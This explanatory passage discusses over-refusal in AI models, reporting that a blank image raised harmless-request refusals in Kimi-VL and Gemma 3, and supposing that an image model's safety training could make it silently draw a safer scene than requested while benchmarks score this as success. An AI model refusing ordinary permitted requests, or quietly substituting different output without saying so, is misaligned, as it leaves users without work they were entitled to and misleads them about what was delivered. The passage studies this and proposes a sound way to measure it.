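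Even a meaningless cue can make a model refuse more often. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested open models that read pictures and answer in text. When the researchers attached a blank image to 1,319 harmless requests, Kimi-VL's refusal rate rose from 5.8% to 23.0% and Gemma 3's rose from 4.5% to 15.6%. Refusals of harmful requests also rose. Gemma refused 29.6% of the harmless requests when the researchers added filler text instead of a blank image, so its response was not specific to images.

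By analogy, an image model trained to refuse gory hospital scenes might learn to refuse ordinary hospital scenes too. These experiments measured only text answers, so they show that such a mechanism is possible but not that current image models have it.

A model can also learn to avoid a subject without refusing. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which plans a picture before drawing it, to turn unsafe requests into safe pictures. On prompts designed to break the rules, 6.7% of its pictures violated policy before external checks, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. If the same training led it to draw a consultation room when asked for a surgery, the user would get a picture and no refusal message, and a benchmark that counted only missing images would score this as a success.

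Developers could test whether safety training makes a model overgeneralize harm by comparing versions from before and after that training, with the external checks switched off. Raters would need to record both refusals and pictures that left out what the user asked for.
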